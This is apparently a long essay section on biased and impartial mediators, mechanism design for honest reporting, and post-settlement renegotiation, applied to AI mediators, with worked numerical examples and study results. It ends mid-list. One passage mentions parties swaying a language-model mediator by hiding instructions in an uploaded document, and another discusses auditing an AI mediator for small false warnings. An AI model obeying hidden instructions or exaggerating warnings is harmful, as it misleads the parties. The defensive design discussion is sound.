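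Influence is another possible explanation. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, says that bias helps, assuming the mediator gets the side it favours to agree. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, gives an example. After talks between Egypt and Israel broke down in March 1975, the United States refused to sign new arms deals with Israel until the two countries reached the Sinai Interim Agreement in September. Egypt could accept a mediator close to Israel because it could obtain Israeli concessions. This explanation depends little on whether Israel believed what the Americans said about Egypt.

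Lee tries to separate impartiality from the mediator's stake in the dispute, using 294 mediations by states in conflicts between 1945 and 1999. Lee argues that impartiality makes the parties trust the mediator to be fair, and a stake makes them trust it to use its resources. Lee finds that the sum of the two matters for success, but neither does alone. A mediator with a large stake can therefore do well despite its bias. A researcher who measured bias through close ties might attribute the stake's effect to bias.

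The studies also define success differently, as a negotiated settlement, a settlement with particular provisions, or an end to the fighting. Svensson chose provisions that earlier research linked to lasting peace, but a war may end without power sharing because the parties didn't need it.

Some of the apparent success of biased mediators may be due to teams that also included neutral ones. Svensson treats mediation as biased if any of the mediators is biased, and according to Menninga, almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved several mediators.

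### How selection can produce a false advantage

Parties choose their mediators, and they may choose biased ones for disputes that are already close to a good settlement. Svensson argues in *Luxory of Choice* that governments and rebels look for a mediator on their own side when they expect an agreement with large concessions, because they want someone to protect their interests. Biased mediators would then be associated with more substantial agreements even if they did nothing to produce them.

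The invented figures below show how much this could distort a comparison. Each type of mediator handles 100 disputes, and impartial mediators do slightly better with both kinds of dispute.

| Invented example | Settled by biased mediators | Settled by impartial mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Large concessions already in sight | 56 of 80 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| No concessions in sight | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
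| All disputes | 61 of 100 (61%) | 39 of 100 (39%) |

Biased mediators appear to lead by 22 percentage points only because most of their disputes were easy. If both types had handled 50 easy and 50 hard disputes, impartial mediators would have led by 52.5 to 47.5 percent. Researchers can correct for this by comparing disputes of equal difficulty, but nobody records whether concessions were "in sight" before the mediator arrived.

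Real disputes show a similar pattern. Crescenzi and colleagues studied claims over land, sea and rivers in the Americas from 1816 to 2001. For each year of each dispute, they listed every state that might have stepped in, which gave 168,031 combinations of dispute, year and potential third party. Third parties stepped in 276 times and reached an agreement 133 times. These cases include arbitration and court rulings, so they don't test mediation alone.

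The researchers measured bias by trade and by similarity of alliances. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of trade with the state defending the status quo raised the predicted chance of mediation by 2,368 percent and the predicted chance of successful mediation by 2,010 percent. But the second figure counts every case without mediation as unsuccessful. Mediation became about 25 times as likely and successful mediation about 21 times as likely, which implies that a slightly smaller share of mediations by close trading partners succeeded.

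When Crescenzi and colleagues then estimated the two steps together, trade no longer had a significant effect on success, and neither did most of their other variables. Mediators whose alliances were similar to those of the state that wanted to change the status quo were still more likely to succeed, but no other measure of bias predicted success. The researchers conclude that mediators and disputants look ahead and use mediation where it is likely to work.

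This correction relies on the assumption that a mediator's power can affect whether mediation happens but not whether it succeeds. That assumption is doubtful because powerful states can offer rewards and make threats. The joint estimates are therefore better evidence of a selection problem than of the true effect of bias.

Some evidence in favour of partial mediators holds up after accounting for selection. Svensson and Mathilda Lindgren studied unarmed conflicts within states and looked at "insider-partial" mediators, people from the society in conflict, such as religious leaders, who are close to one side. These mediators tended to work on less intense conflicts, but they improved the chances of a settlement even after the researchers took this into account. Insiders know more about the parties and have to go on living among them, which gives them a reason to stay honest. An AI mediator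 doesn't gain that knowledge or that reason for honesty by favouring one side.

### Mediators who lean in both directions

Two studies suggest that mediation works better when each side has a supporter among the mediators. *Leanings and Dealings* covers every civil war mediation by an international organisation between 1975 and 2004. Organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members supported neither. Greater trade leverage also improved the chances of success, so part of what member states contribute may be economic influence.

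Menninga tested balanced teams more directly, using civil war mediation from 1989 to 2005. A balanced team includes some mediators biased towards the government and others biased towards the rebels, so it can reassure each side about the other's promises and reveal information to both. Balance made an agreement more likely, but only in small teams. It also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way Menninga expected. Large teams can also fail to coordinate, as in Burundi, where mediators sent the parties different signals and undermined the peace process.

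These findings weaken the simple division of mediators into biased and neutral. An organisation with friends on both sides may look impartial even though its members care a great deal about the terms of a settlement. An AI mediator with no interest in the terms is closer to the disinterested organisations, which did worse.

### Models in which bias changes the terms or makes no difference

In some later models, bias need not affect the chance of peace. In *Biased Mediation*, where parties accept a moderately biased mediator, the mediator recommends a larger share for its favourite and in return gives the other party a better chance of a peaceful settlement. A biased AI system could therefore have the same agreement rate as an impartial one while consistently giving one party worse terms, and a builder who measured only agreements would miss the bias.

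Salamanca models a mediator that commits to a rule for turning what an informed party says into advice for an uninformed one. The mediator is biased if its rule maximises one party's expected welfare. For most combinations of assumptions, the direction of the bias makes no difference. It matters when the informed party is unlikely to want to lie but the two parties would respond very differently to the truth. In that case, the mediator can help if it favours the uninformed party but passes on no information if it favours the informed one.

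To see why silence might serve the informed party, suppose a passenger knows whether a delay caused a small loss or a large one, and the airline thinks the two equally likely. Both would like the airline to pay $400 for a large loss. For a small loss, the airline would like to pay nothing and the passenger wants $250. If the airline learns nothing, it pays $200, halfway between its two preferred payments.

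In the model, a party's dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between the payment and the amount they wanted. If the mediator says nothing, the passenger's average dissatisfaction is (50² + 200²)/2 = 21,250. If the airline learns the truth, it is (250² + 0²)/2 = 31,250. Disclosure helps a passenger with a large loss but hurts passengers on average, so a mediator acting for passengers in general would keep quiet. This happens whenever the difference between the airline's two preferred payments (here $400) is more than twice the difference between the passenger's (here $150).

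Salamanca points out that the result fits Svensson's civil war findings if the government is the uninformed party and the rebels know their own strength. In the model, the informed party may also accept a mediator that favours the other side, because refusing could reveal what they know. For example, a passenger with a small loss might prefer to refuse a mediator that favours the airline, but refusing could reveal that the loss was small. The informed party does refuse if the conflict of interest is so large that mediation would hurt them whatever they know. High acceptance of a company's AI mediator would therefore not show that its customers consider it fair.

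### What a builder can infer

Experiments could avoid the selection problem by assigning mediators at random. There is little laboratory evidence on biased mediators, even human ones, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people negotiate through an AI mediator whose allegiance they knew. Svensson and Karen Brounéus randomly selected who joined a dialogue programme in Ethiopia, but that doesn't test the effect of the mediator's allegiance.

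The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with software. A platform could send every party the same warning from a mediator randomly chosen to work for them, for the other side or for neither, and truthfully tell them which. This would require three systems that really had those allegiances, and the comparison would include only cases in which all three would have given the warning. Detecting a rise in concessions from 50 to 60 percent would take roughly 400 disputes in each group. If customers picked their own mediator, the problem in the invented table would return.

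Until someone runs such a test, any conclusion about disclosed allegiance in AI mediators is an inference from human cases. Svensson lists four ways in which biased mediators can be effective: they protect their side, reveal information, deliver their side's concessions and counterbalance cheating over concessions. An AI mediator that can only send messages could reveal information, but the other three would be difficult. An airline could change this by authorising its mediator to approve refunds of up to, say, $300. The passenger would then gain something from dealing with a system that openly works for the airline. Without that authority, disclosure would still be honest, but the mediator would lack the main advantage that Zartman attributes to biased mediators.

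Calling a mediator neutral may not settle how the parties see it either. Norway tried to mediate between Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group. It supported the organisation through which the Tigers took part in the peace process, and the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as partial to the Tigers. Svensson describes this as a general dilemma, because treating unequal parties identically can weaken the weaker one, but helping that party looks like taking sides. An AI mediator faces the same dilemma when it explains a lease to a tenant who has no lawyer, because the landlord may think it is taking the tenant's side. It would probably help to tell both parties at the start what assistance each will receive.

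Evidence from human mediation supports paired mediators more strongly than a single biased one, at least in small teams. This supports giving each party its own aligned system, provided the two systems have different objectives. If a developer rewarded both only for agreement, both would have the same reason to exaggerate, however they were labeled.

A large enough expected penalty can keep an impartial mediator honest, as the earlier example of auditing showed. In Crescenzi and colleagues' model, the expected penalty is the size of the lie multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a false warning is again worth 0.05 to the mediator. If the warning completely reverses the evidence, a lie of size 1, a chance of detection above 5 percent deters it. If an exaggeration of size 0.2 would win the same concession, the chance of detection must exceed 25 percent. Auditors of an AI mediator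 should therefore look especially hard for small exaggerations, such as describing a party who will probably settle as "quite likely to walk away".

Crescenzi and colleagues expected democracies to be more honest mediators because a free press would expose their lies. Democracies did mediate more often, but once the researchers accounted for selection effects, a mediator's level of democracy had no significant effect on success. Dropping the United States from the data also removed democracy's effect on how often a country mediated. The case for auditing an impartial AI mediator therefore rests mainly on the theoretical model. An operator would have to test whether parties who know about the audits give the mediator's warnings more weight.

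## Getting the parties to tell the mediator the truth

In the argument about bias, the mediator already has a hint about each party's resolve, but an AI mediator usually has to ask the parties for one. In the oven example, a café owner who would bluff the baker would also bluff a mediator who might pass the message on. Kydd concludes that mediators have to discount what both sides say about their resolve.

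### When a go-between adds nothing

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) proves this formally. In its simplest case, two countries divide something worth 1. The first makes a single offer, and the second accepts it or fights. Suppose the first country would win a war with probability 0.4 and fighting would cost it 0.1. The second country's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which.

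An opponent with the low cost will let the first country keep up to 0.5, and one with the high cost will let it keep up to 0.9. Demanding 0.5 guarantees peace, but demanding 0.9 is worth more on average (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6), so the first country demands 0.9 even though this leads to war half the time.

A mediator who talks to the second country in private can't both get the truth and pass it on credibly. If the mediator passes on what it hears and the first country believes it, the first country will leave a low-cost opponent 0.5 and a high-cost opponent only 0.1, so a high-cost opponent will claim that its cost is low. If the mediator gives the same report whatever it hears, the second country can safely admit to a high cost, but the first country learns nothing and keeps 0.9 as before.

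The theorem says that parties can reach the same outcomes by talking to each other as they can through a mediator. It covers mediators with any bias, any number of meetings, and both private and public messages. It needs four assumptions:

- The parties are unsure about each other's costs of fighting, and not about who would win.
- Either party can reject a settlement that is worse for it than fighting.
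- The mediator knows only what the parties say and can't check it.
- The mediator can't change the parties' options or payoffs.

The proof replaces the mediator with a lottery. Each party announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which selects one of the mediator's possible recommendations with the same probability the mediator would have used. Neither party can rig the draw alone. Learning the other party's cost gives neither side a reason to back out, because it doesn't change what a fight would be worth to them. But the proof requires both parties to refuse to settle if either departs from this procedure, even when both would rather settle than fight. Real negotiators may settle anyway, so a mediator could matter more in practice than the theorem implies.

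Mediators can help when one of the assumptions fails. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the US envoy Robert Gates brought both governments American intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither would gain from a war. A mediator can also set the agenda, offer rewards, or help parties that can't talk directly. Norway, for example, gave the Israeli government cover for secret talks with the Palestinians when direct negotiations faced strong opposition in Israel.

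A chatbot that reads only the parties' messages meets the third assumption, but one that can also check invoices and delivery records does not. If the theorem applies to AI, access to evidence should help a mediator more than skill at relaying messages.

The historical evidence for the theorem is weaker than Fey and Ramsay suggest. They reanalysed data on 688 disputes, most of them after 1945, and found that arbitration and conciliation had a statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended, but go-betweens without prior fact-finding did not. However, their estimate for go-betweens is a 48 percent increase in the odds, with a margin of error that runs from a decrease to more than a tripling, so the data don't rule out a large effect. The theorem is also hard to reconcile fully with an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students negotiated a border dispute. Students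 whose mediator only relayed messages and offered a sounding board reached agreement more often than those without a mediator, although their payoffs were no better.

### A rule that lets some talks fail

Economists who work on mechanism design study rules that give people a reason to reveal what they know. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) defines a mediator in this field as one that commits to a rule in advance, takes a private report from each party, and then privately recommends an action to each. Roger Myerson showed that a designer can limit the search to rules under which every party does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation.

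Such a rule may have to let some talks fail. Suppose a weak party that admits its weakness gets 0.5. If it claims to be tough, it gets 0.6 when a deal follows and 0.2 when the talks fail. If a fraction *f* of tough claims end in failure, claiming to be tough is worth

0.6(1 − *f*) + 0.2*f* = 0.6 − 0.4*f*.

This is no more than 0.5 only if *f* is at least 0.25, so honesty is in a party's interest only if at least 25 percent of tough claims end in failure. The mediator can't tell a bluffer from a party that really is tough, so honest tough parties lose deals too. If only one side has a secret and that side is tough half the time, 12.5 percent of all talks will fail even though nobody lies.

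*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a rule of this kind can prevent more fights than simple forms of direct talks, and as many as an arbitrator who can impose settlements. The result differs from Fey and Ramsay's because the parties in this model are unsure who would win, so a party that discovers its opponent is weak has more to gain from fighting.

Their rule applies to a game in which two players divide 100 points. Each player is equally likely to be strong or weak. A fight destroys 30 points. A strong player who fights a weak one gets the remaining 70, and players of equal strength get 35 each.

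| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 for the strong player five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 half the time, otherwise quits, and they fight |

A weak player expects 43.75 points whether it reports honestly or claims to be strong, so it gains nothing by bluffing. If everyone is honest and accepts the recommendations, 87.5 percent of disputes end peacefully.

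The rule depends on the mediator keeping each player's report secret. A strong player who is offered 50 can't tell whether the opponent is strong or weak, and would fight if it knew the opponent was weak. If the players reported honestly to each other instead, a strong player would insist on 70 from every weak one. Weak players would then be more tempted to bluff, and to deter them, 80 percent of the meetings between players who both claimed to be strong would have to end in a fight. The share of all disputes that end peacefully would fall to 80 percent.

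### Whether anyone would carry out the rule

When both players have claimed to be strong and the rule requires the mediator to quit, the mediator knows that both would accept 50–50. Kydd objects that a mediator who wants peace will not cause a conflict that it could prevent. If the players expect the mediator to recommend 50–50 every time, a weak player gets 56.25 points from bluffing and 43.75 from honesty. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediators who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

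*Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (Eilat and Pauzner, 2021) studies the same weakness in sales. The intermediary can't commit to blocking a trade that it believes is worthwhile, so it does best by asking each side only for a broad range. It can then turn down some good trades because it doesn't know that they are good. This doesn't always help. If the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, the intermediary does no better than posting a price of $500, which produces an average gain of $125. With full commitment, the best rule blocks every trade worth less than $250 and produces an average gain of about $141, or about $16 more per negotiation.

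Eilat and Pauzner mention a "hard-wired machine" as one way to obtain this commitment. A fixed program could be that machine, because it can be built without a preference for peace that might keep it from quitting when the time comes. Its operator could publish the rule, let an outsider confirm that the program runs the published version, and make the random draws in a way that both parties can check. Even so, the operator, the parties or the language model could undo the commitment. The discussion of them below is inferred from the theory.

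An operator that charges per settlement, or whose customers compare settlement rates, gains in the short run by overriding the program when it would let a mediation fail. A single secret override doesn't make parties less honest, but once they expect overrides, more of them will claim to be tough. The operator could reduce this risk by fixing the program's version at the start of each dispute and letting a third party control changes.

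The parties can renegotiate after the mediator quits. In the table above, it quits only when both have claimed to be strong, so each learns what the other claimed, and they can agree on 50–50 by themselves. In the simpler example, let *r* be the share of failed talks that the parties later rescue with the same deal, worth 0.6 to the bluffer. The share of tough claims that must fail is then

0.25 / (1 − *r*).

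If the parties rescue half of the failed talks, talks must at first fail after 50 percent of tough claims for honesty to be the better choice. If they rescue more than three-quarters, no failure rate is high enough. AI could make this problem worse, because the parties can start a new session within minutes, perhaps with another provider. Software may be better than a human at following the rule but worse at making failure final. A fixed court date would help, because it limits the time for another attempt.

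If a language model decides when to quit, a party could also sway it by pleading or by hiding instructions in an uploaded document. It would be safer for the model to explain the process and ask each party to choose its report from a fixed menu, while ordinary code makes the recommendation and the random draw. Each party should confirm its choice so that the model can't record a confident tone as a claim of toughness.

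### A laboratory test with a computer mediator

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (*Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, 2020) tested the rule in the table with 144 participants, mostly students, who played for money. They also tested a version in which only a third of the players were strong. Participants negotiated directly, through another participant acting as mediator, and through a computer whose rule stayed on screen throughout.

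| Result | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, half of players strong | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who admitted it, a third strong | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Disputes ending in peace, half strong | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Disputes ending in peace, a third strong | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The computer made weak players more honest, but it did not produce more peace than direct talks. The theory had predicted that 87.5 and 77.8 percent of the disputes mediated by the computer would end peacefully.

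One reason is that many weak players still bluffed, which made the computer quit more often. In the version with equal numbers of strong and weak players, strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals. If everyone is honest, a strong player who receives this offer would average exactly 50 points by fighting. Even a little bluffing by weak players raises that average and makes it better to reject the offer. If only 57 percent of weak players are honest and the rest claim to be strong, the average is about 51.

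A builder could choose a rule that still works when some parties lie, in exchange for a lower predicted success rate. If the mediator's recommendations never hid what the opponent had reported, the predicted rate of peace would be 80 percent instead of 87.5, but strong players would still have reason to accept 50–50 when a few weak players bluffed. In the simpler example, a builder might let 35 percent of tough claims fail instead of 25. Honesty would then be worth 0.04 more than bluffing, so a party that slightly misjudged the odds would still do best by telling the truth.

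The computer had a published rule and the human mediators had none, which may explain the whole difference in the table, so the results don't establish that people are more honest with machines. The human mediators also had a different incentive: they earned 60 points for an accepted proposal, 40 for quitting and 20 for a rejected proposal. A fair comparison would need a human who followed the same published rule. Participants also had 20 rounds to learn how the computer responded, whereas a customer with one refund dispute has no practice. An AI mediator would have to explain in plain words why bluffing doesn't help, and the customer would have to believe the explanation.

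### Making honesty pay with a second issue

Adding an issue can make honesty pay without sacrificing any good deals. Kesten and Özyurt (2024), in *Strategy-proof Multi-Issue Mediation*, give an example with a buyer and a seller who each value an item at either $200 or $600. If they trade, they also receive an extra benefit of $400 to divide between them, and both know this. (The amounts are scaled up from the original.) The mediator asks for their valuations and applies this rule:

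| Seller's report | Buyer's report | Price | Who gets the extra $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $600 | $400 | Half each |
| $200 | $200 | $200 | Seller |
| $600 | $600 | $600 | Buyer |
| $600 | $200 | No trade | Nobody |

A seller who values the item at $200 and says so gains $400 whatever the buyer reports. If that seller claims $600 instead, they still gain $400 if the buyer reports $600, but gain nothing if the buyer reports $200. A seller who really values the item at $600 gains nothing either way. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

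This rule avoids Kydd's objection because the mediator never has to block a deal that it believes would leave the parties better off. When it refuses a trade, the extra $400 would only offset the $400 by which the seller's reported valuation exceeds the buyer's. The parties could still try to renegotiate after a refusal. The rule also only works if the extra benefit is large enough, both sides know about it, and it disappears without a deal. An AI mediator that is good at finding additional issues might find such a benefit, but nobody seems to have tested that.

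Dinc, Kesten and Özyurt (2026), in *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, are testing a mechanism from this line of work. They plan to recruit 480 participants, half of whom will bargain through an algorithm and half directly with each other. In each half, only some participants will see cues to their counterpart's gender. The researchers will measure sincerity by how far participants' demands exceed what they would receive without a deal. They will also measure how often the parties agree and how fair the outcomes are. They have published no results, and the registered end date is March 2027. The study has no human mediator, so it will not show whether people are more honest with an algorithm than with a person in that role.

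### What a caucus has to keep secret

Even under a rule that rewards honesty, a party may keep quiet if it fears what will happen to the information later. Kim (2026), in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, argues that parties are willing to negotiate because they assume that what they say in caucus will stay confidential. Kim warns that parties who put their case files into a commercial AI tool may leave confidential material with a third party or accidentally waive attorney-client privilege. The warning is about tools the parties use themselves, but typing the same material into an AI mediator would presumably create similar risks.

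Poor confidentiality also makes it harder to deter bluffing. In the 25 percent example, suppose a weak party expects to lose 0.05 in later disputes if it admits its weakness. Honesty is then worth 0.45 instead of 0.5, so 37.5 percent of tough claims must end in failure.

An AI mediator could leak a disclosure by repeating it, especially if both caucuses share a conversation history. Separate histories would prevent this, whether the parties type for themselves or send software agents. But a proposal can still reveal a secret. If the baker confides a limit of $6,000 and the mediator then proposes $6,100, the café owner can guess roughly where the limit is. Publishing the mediator's rule for choosing proposals makes such guesses easier. In the game above, a player who is offered 70 knows that the opponent admitted to being weak. The admission stays hidden only when the mediator occasionally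 proposes 50–50 instead.

A party that can restart a session with an AI mediator could also enter one claim after another and watch how the proposals change, which a human mediator would notice. The operator can prevent this by accepting only one report from each party per dispute and not letting them change it.

The operator may also threaten secrecy. A company that supplies the mediator for its own refund disputes could record how little each customer was willing to accept and use this against them next time. It could also train a later model on the caucuses. Deleting the records would protect customers, but outsiders need them to check whether the mediator gave false warnings. One compromise is to let auditors test the system on invented disputes and have someone other than the company keep the real transcripts, but only briefly. Once parties have signed a deal they can fall back on, they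 have less to fear from the other side, but the operator could still reuse what they disclose.

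## Improving a deal after it has been signed

In *Post-settlement settlements* (1985), Howard Raiffa proposed that parties keep their signed deal as a fallback while they look for a better one. A third party talks to each of them in private and then proposes a replacement. The original deal stands unless both accept. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes a simpler version without a mediator, in which the parties pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they can improve it. This requires each party to reveal its wishes directly to the other.

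### Why a fixed price makes disclosure safer

Suppose the café owner needs the oven this week for an opening. As before, early delivery is worth an extra $800 to the café and would cost the baker $200. While they are still negotiating the price, the owner hides the deadline, because the baker could use it to hold out for a higher price.

Once the owner and the baker have signed at $7,500 for delivery in a month, the baker can no longer use the owner's deadline to raise that price. So the owner can tell the mediator about the deadline, and the mediator can propose delivery this week for $8,000, which leaves each of them $300 better off. If the baker insists on $8,400, the owner can refuse and still get the oven in a month for $7,500.

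Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, make this argument about the buyer of a web domain with a product launch coming up. They say that disclosure at this stage brings no benefit at worst. That is right if the alternative is silence, but lying might bring more than either disclosure or silence. If the mediator splits the reported gain equally and the owner claims that early delivery is worth only $400, the surcharge falls from $500 to $300. If the baker also exaggerates and reports a cost of $500, the mediator finds no gain to split and they miss the trade. The parties therefore still have a reason to bluff, but $600 is at stake instead of the original $3,000.

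An auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), which Yang and Nyarko cite, supports the idea that timing matters. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. When that location was also the cheapest for suppliers, revealing it before the auction could let competition drive the price down. Only 42 percent of bidders recommended it before the auction, but 94 percent of winners did so afterwards, when they could keep the savings. Other studies suggest that a better fallback doesn't make negotiators more open and may make them less so.

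Disclosure is still risky if the parties will deal with each other again. Suppose the café also buys bread from the baker, who learns how much the café will pay for speed and adds $50 to each of its next ten rush orders. These surcharges total $500, which is more than the $300 the café gained. A confidential mediator can't fully prevent this, because the baker can get some idea of what speed is worth to the café from the proposed $500.

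Expecting a second stage could also distort the first. The baker might leave delivery out of the initial talks to charge for it later. If no deal is possible without early delivery, holding it back would cause an impasse, and the second stage would never happen.

### An experiment with an AI mediator

Yang and Nyarko tested the procedure in January 2026 with 344 US adults recruited online. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. They negotiated by text chat and could make binding offers. Participants received $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good their final agreement was.

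In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each participant in private for three minutes. It had the agreement and the chat transcript, but only those parts of the participants' confidential instructions that they chose to paste in. A second GPT-4.1 agent used the agreement and both interviews to draft a replacement. Each participant saw the two versions side by side and privately accepted or rejected the new one.

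Both parties accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, only one party accepted in nine, and neither accepted in one. Participants in the treatment group also gave higher ratings on four of five questions, each on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
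| Other side seems satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 |

Satisfaction with the agreement differed by 0.74 points, with a margin of error from 0.38 to 1.11. The difference in clarity was too small to distinguish from chance.

The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They also added other terms. Seventy proposals covered the closing date and payment, 65 covered how to transfer the domain and who would pay the fees, and 44 contained additional promises between the parties. Thirty-three dealt with assurances about the domain or related assets, and 21 with written documentation. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had contained any terms besides the price, and most of the extra terms that participants wrote restated the price or who would own the domain.

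Some of the AI's ideas seem to have been unwelcome. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other topic, but only 29 of the 105 participants whose views Yang and Nyarko could classify wanted it. The AI interviewer could suggest terms, so it probably raised this one itself. Practical terms were more popular. For example, 53 of 80 wanted one about the timing of the transfer.

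### What the acceptance rate can prove

Yang and Nyarko take the 87 percent acceptance rate as a sign that the AI routinely found Pareto improvements. But they attached no measurable value to the added terms, so nobody can check whether each party gained. People may accept a proposal because it sounds helpful, because they haven't noticed how a clause hurts them, or because they want to finish. The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance. They told participants that their bonus would depend on the full agreement, "including price and other terms", and every proposal contained other terms. Some participants may have assumed that a longer agreement would earn them more.

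The satisfaction ratings may not reflect better terms, because only the treatment group was interviewed. As Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, being asked what they wanted and then offered a "win-win" may have made people happier whatever the terms were. The clarity ratings give this explanation some support, because they did not rise as expected even though terms about payment and transfer should have made the agreements easier to carry out. However, the control group's average clarity rating was already 6.17 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

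Yang and Nyarko also told participants that they were not competing with their partner for the bonus and that both could do well. Many real buyers and sellers also care only about their own side of the deal, but nobody reminds them that the other side's success does not hurt them. The reminder may have made participants more open in the interviews and less suspicious of the proposal.

The experiment also doesn't show that a fixed price makes people more honest, because no group had an AI interview before agreeing on a price. Most of the added terms didn't depend on a secret. Pairs seem more often to have overlooked a term, such as a delivery date, than to have hidden their reason for wanting it, as a café owner might hide a deadline. The treatment group knew from the start that an AI would look for improvements, yet 16 percent of its first agreements contained extra terms, compared with 10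 percent of the control group's. These figures give no sign that people held terms back for the second stage, but so few pairs included extra terms that the experiment would have been unlikely to detect it.

A stronger experiment would give each participant a private score for every possible term, so researchers could calculate who gained. It would also need a group of pairs who had the interview but then received their own agreement back in more polished wording. If 80 percent of those pairs also accepted, acceptance would be a poor measure of the quality of the terms.

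### Why earlier software improved so few deals

Researchers had tried the same idea with older software. Each negotiator rated the possible terms before bargaining, and after an agreement the software used the ratings to look for Pareto improvements. It found many, but few negotiators accepted them.

For *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997), Rangaswamy and Shell built a system called Negotiation Assistant. The other two trials used Inspire, a website on which people negotiated a contract for bicycle parts. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) counted individual users, and *Why can't we settle again?* (Gettinger, Filzmoser and Köszegi, 2016) counted pairs.

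| Trial | Deals that the software could improve | Tried to improve them | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangaswamy and Shell | 14 pairs | 6 | 3 |
| Cray and Kersten | 318 people | 66 | 40 |
| Gettinger and colleagues | 163 pairs | 52 | 21 |

Part of the contrast with Yang and Nyarko arises because Inspire users had to opt in to the second stage, while everyone in the AI trial who had reached a deal received a finished proposal. Among those who did opt in to the earlier systems, between 40 and 61 percent succeeded, still well below the AI trial's 87 percent. But success in the earlier systems meant a better score, while in the AI trial it meant only that both parties accepted the proposal.

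Yang and Nyarko suggest two main reasons for the earlier results. First, the ratings were out of date. Rangaswamy and Shell's participants reported that their preferences had shifted while they bargained, and Inspire didn't let users revise their ratings afterwards. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* offers the same explanation for Inspire's low acceptance rate. Second, improving the deal meant going back to the other party, which brought back the discomfort of haggling. Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, show that negotiating can also make people less motivated to perform well afterwards, so a homeowner who haggles with a landscaper may end up with a worse garden.

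The evidence on discomfort is mixed. Cray and Kersten found that people who had sent more offers were more likely to enter the second stage, and that how friendly they had found the other side made no difference. If haggling put people off, those who had done the most of it should have been the least willing to continue. But they may have continued because the long negotiation left them less satisfied with the result.

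Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, question whether people who refused were making a mistake. A negotiator may start to care about fairness or compassion only after meeting the other party, and their distrust of computers may resurface when one proposes a new deal. The software's "improvement" then ignores something that matters to them. Kersten and Mallory conclude that such systems should help people understand the problem and their own priorities instead of promoting solutions. Their argument also applies in reverse to Yang and Nyarko's result, because accepting a proposal doesn't prove that it was good.

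An AI mediator avoids both of the problems that Yang and Nyarko identify, because it asks about preferences in ordinary conversation after the deal and the parties never have to haggle again. It is unknown which of these changes matters more, or whether either does. Negotiation Assistant, though, seems to have helped more before agreement than after it. With the software, 29 of 68 pairs found a deal that made good use of the available trades, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

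### Owing a duty to both parties

Yang and Nyarko call their mediator an "information fiduciary". A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, who must by law be loyal to the person relying on them. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) argues that companies that collect personal data should have similar duties, because their users depend on and are vulnerable to them.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) replies that a company can't be loyal to its users if its directors must put shareholders first and its profits come from exploiting data. Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label will make lawmakers complacent about the power of large platforms. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) answers that corporate law would require directors to obey a law protecting users. Goldman Sachs, for example, often has fiduciary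 duties to its customers even though its directors owe loyalty to shareholders.

Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker in their case, because their system serves two people in one transaction and doesn't make money from their information. That is true of the experiment, but a company selling the service would have shareholders and might well want to reuse the interviews.

Even a mediator with no commercial interest would have two clients who want different things, which is a separate problem from a conflict between users and shareholders. Early delivery at any surcharge between $200 and $800 is a Pareto improvement, but a mediator completely loyal to the café would propose $201, and one completely loyal to the baker would propose $799. Similarly, if the baker confided that the oven had a fault, an adviser to the café would have to pass this on, while an adviser to the baker would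 have to keep it secret.

A promise of loyalty to both parties is therefore too broad for a mediator to keep, but narrower duties seem workable. The mediator would not reveal or reuse what a party tells it, would propose nothing that leaves either party worse off by its own account, and would divide any gain by a rule that both have seen. It should also warn both parties that it will not advise them on whether the original deal was wise, and it needs a stated policy on hidden faults and other facts that the law requires a seller to disclose.

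### Running the procedure

The experiments and the theory suggest the following steps, though nobody has tested this exact version.

1. The parties sign a complete and binding deal, which stands unless both accept a replacement.
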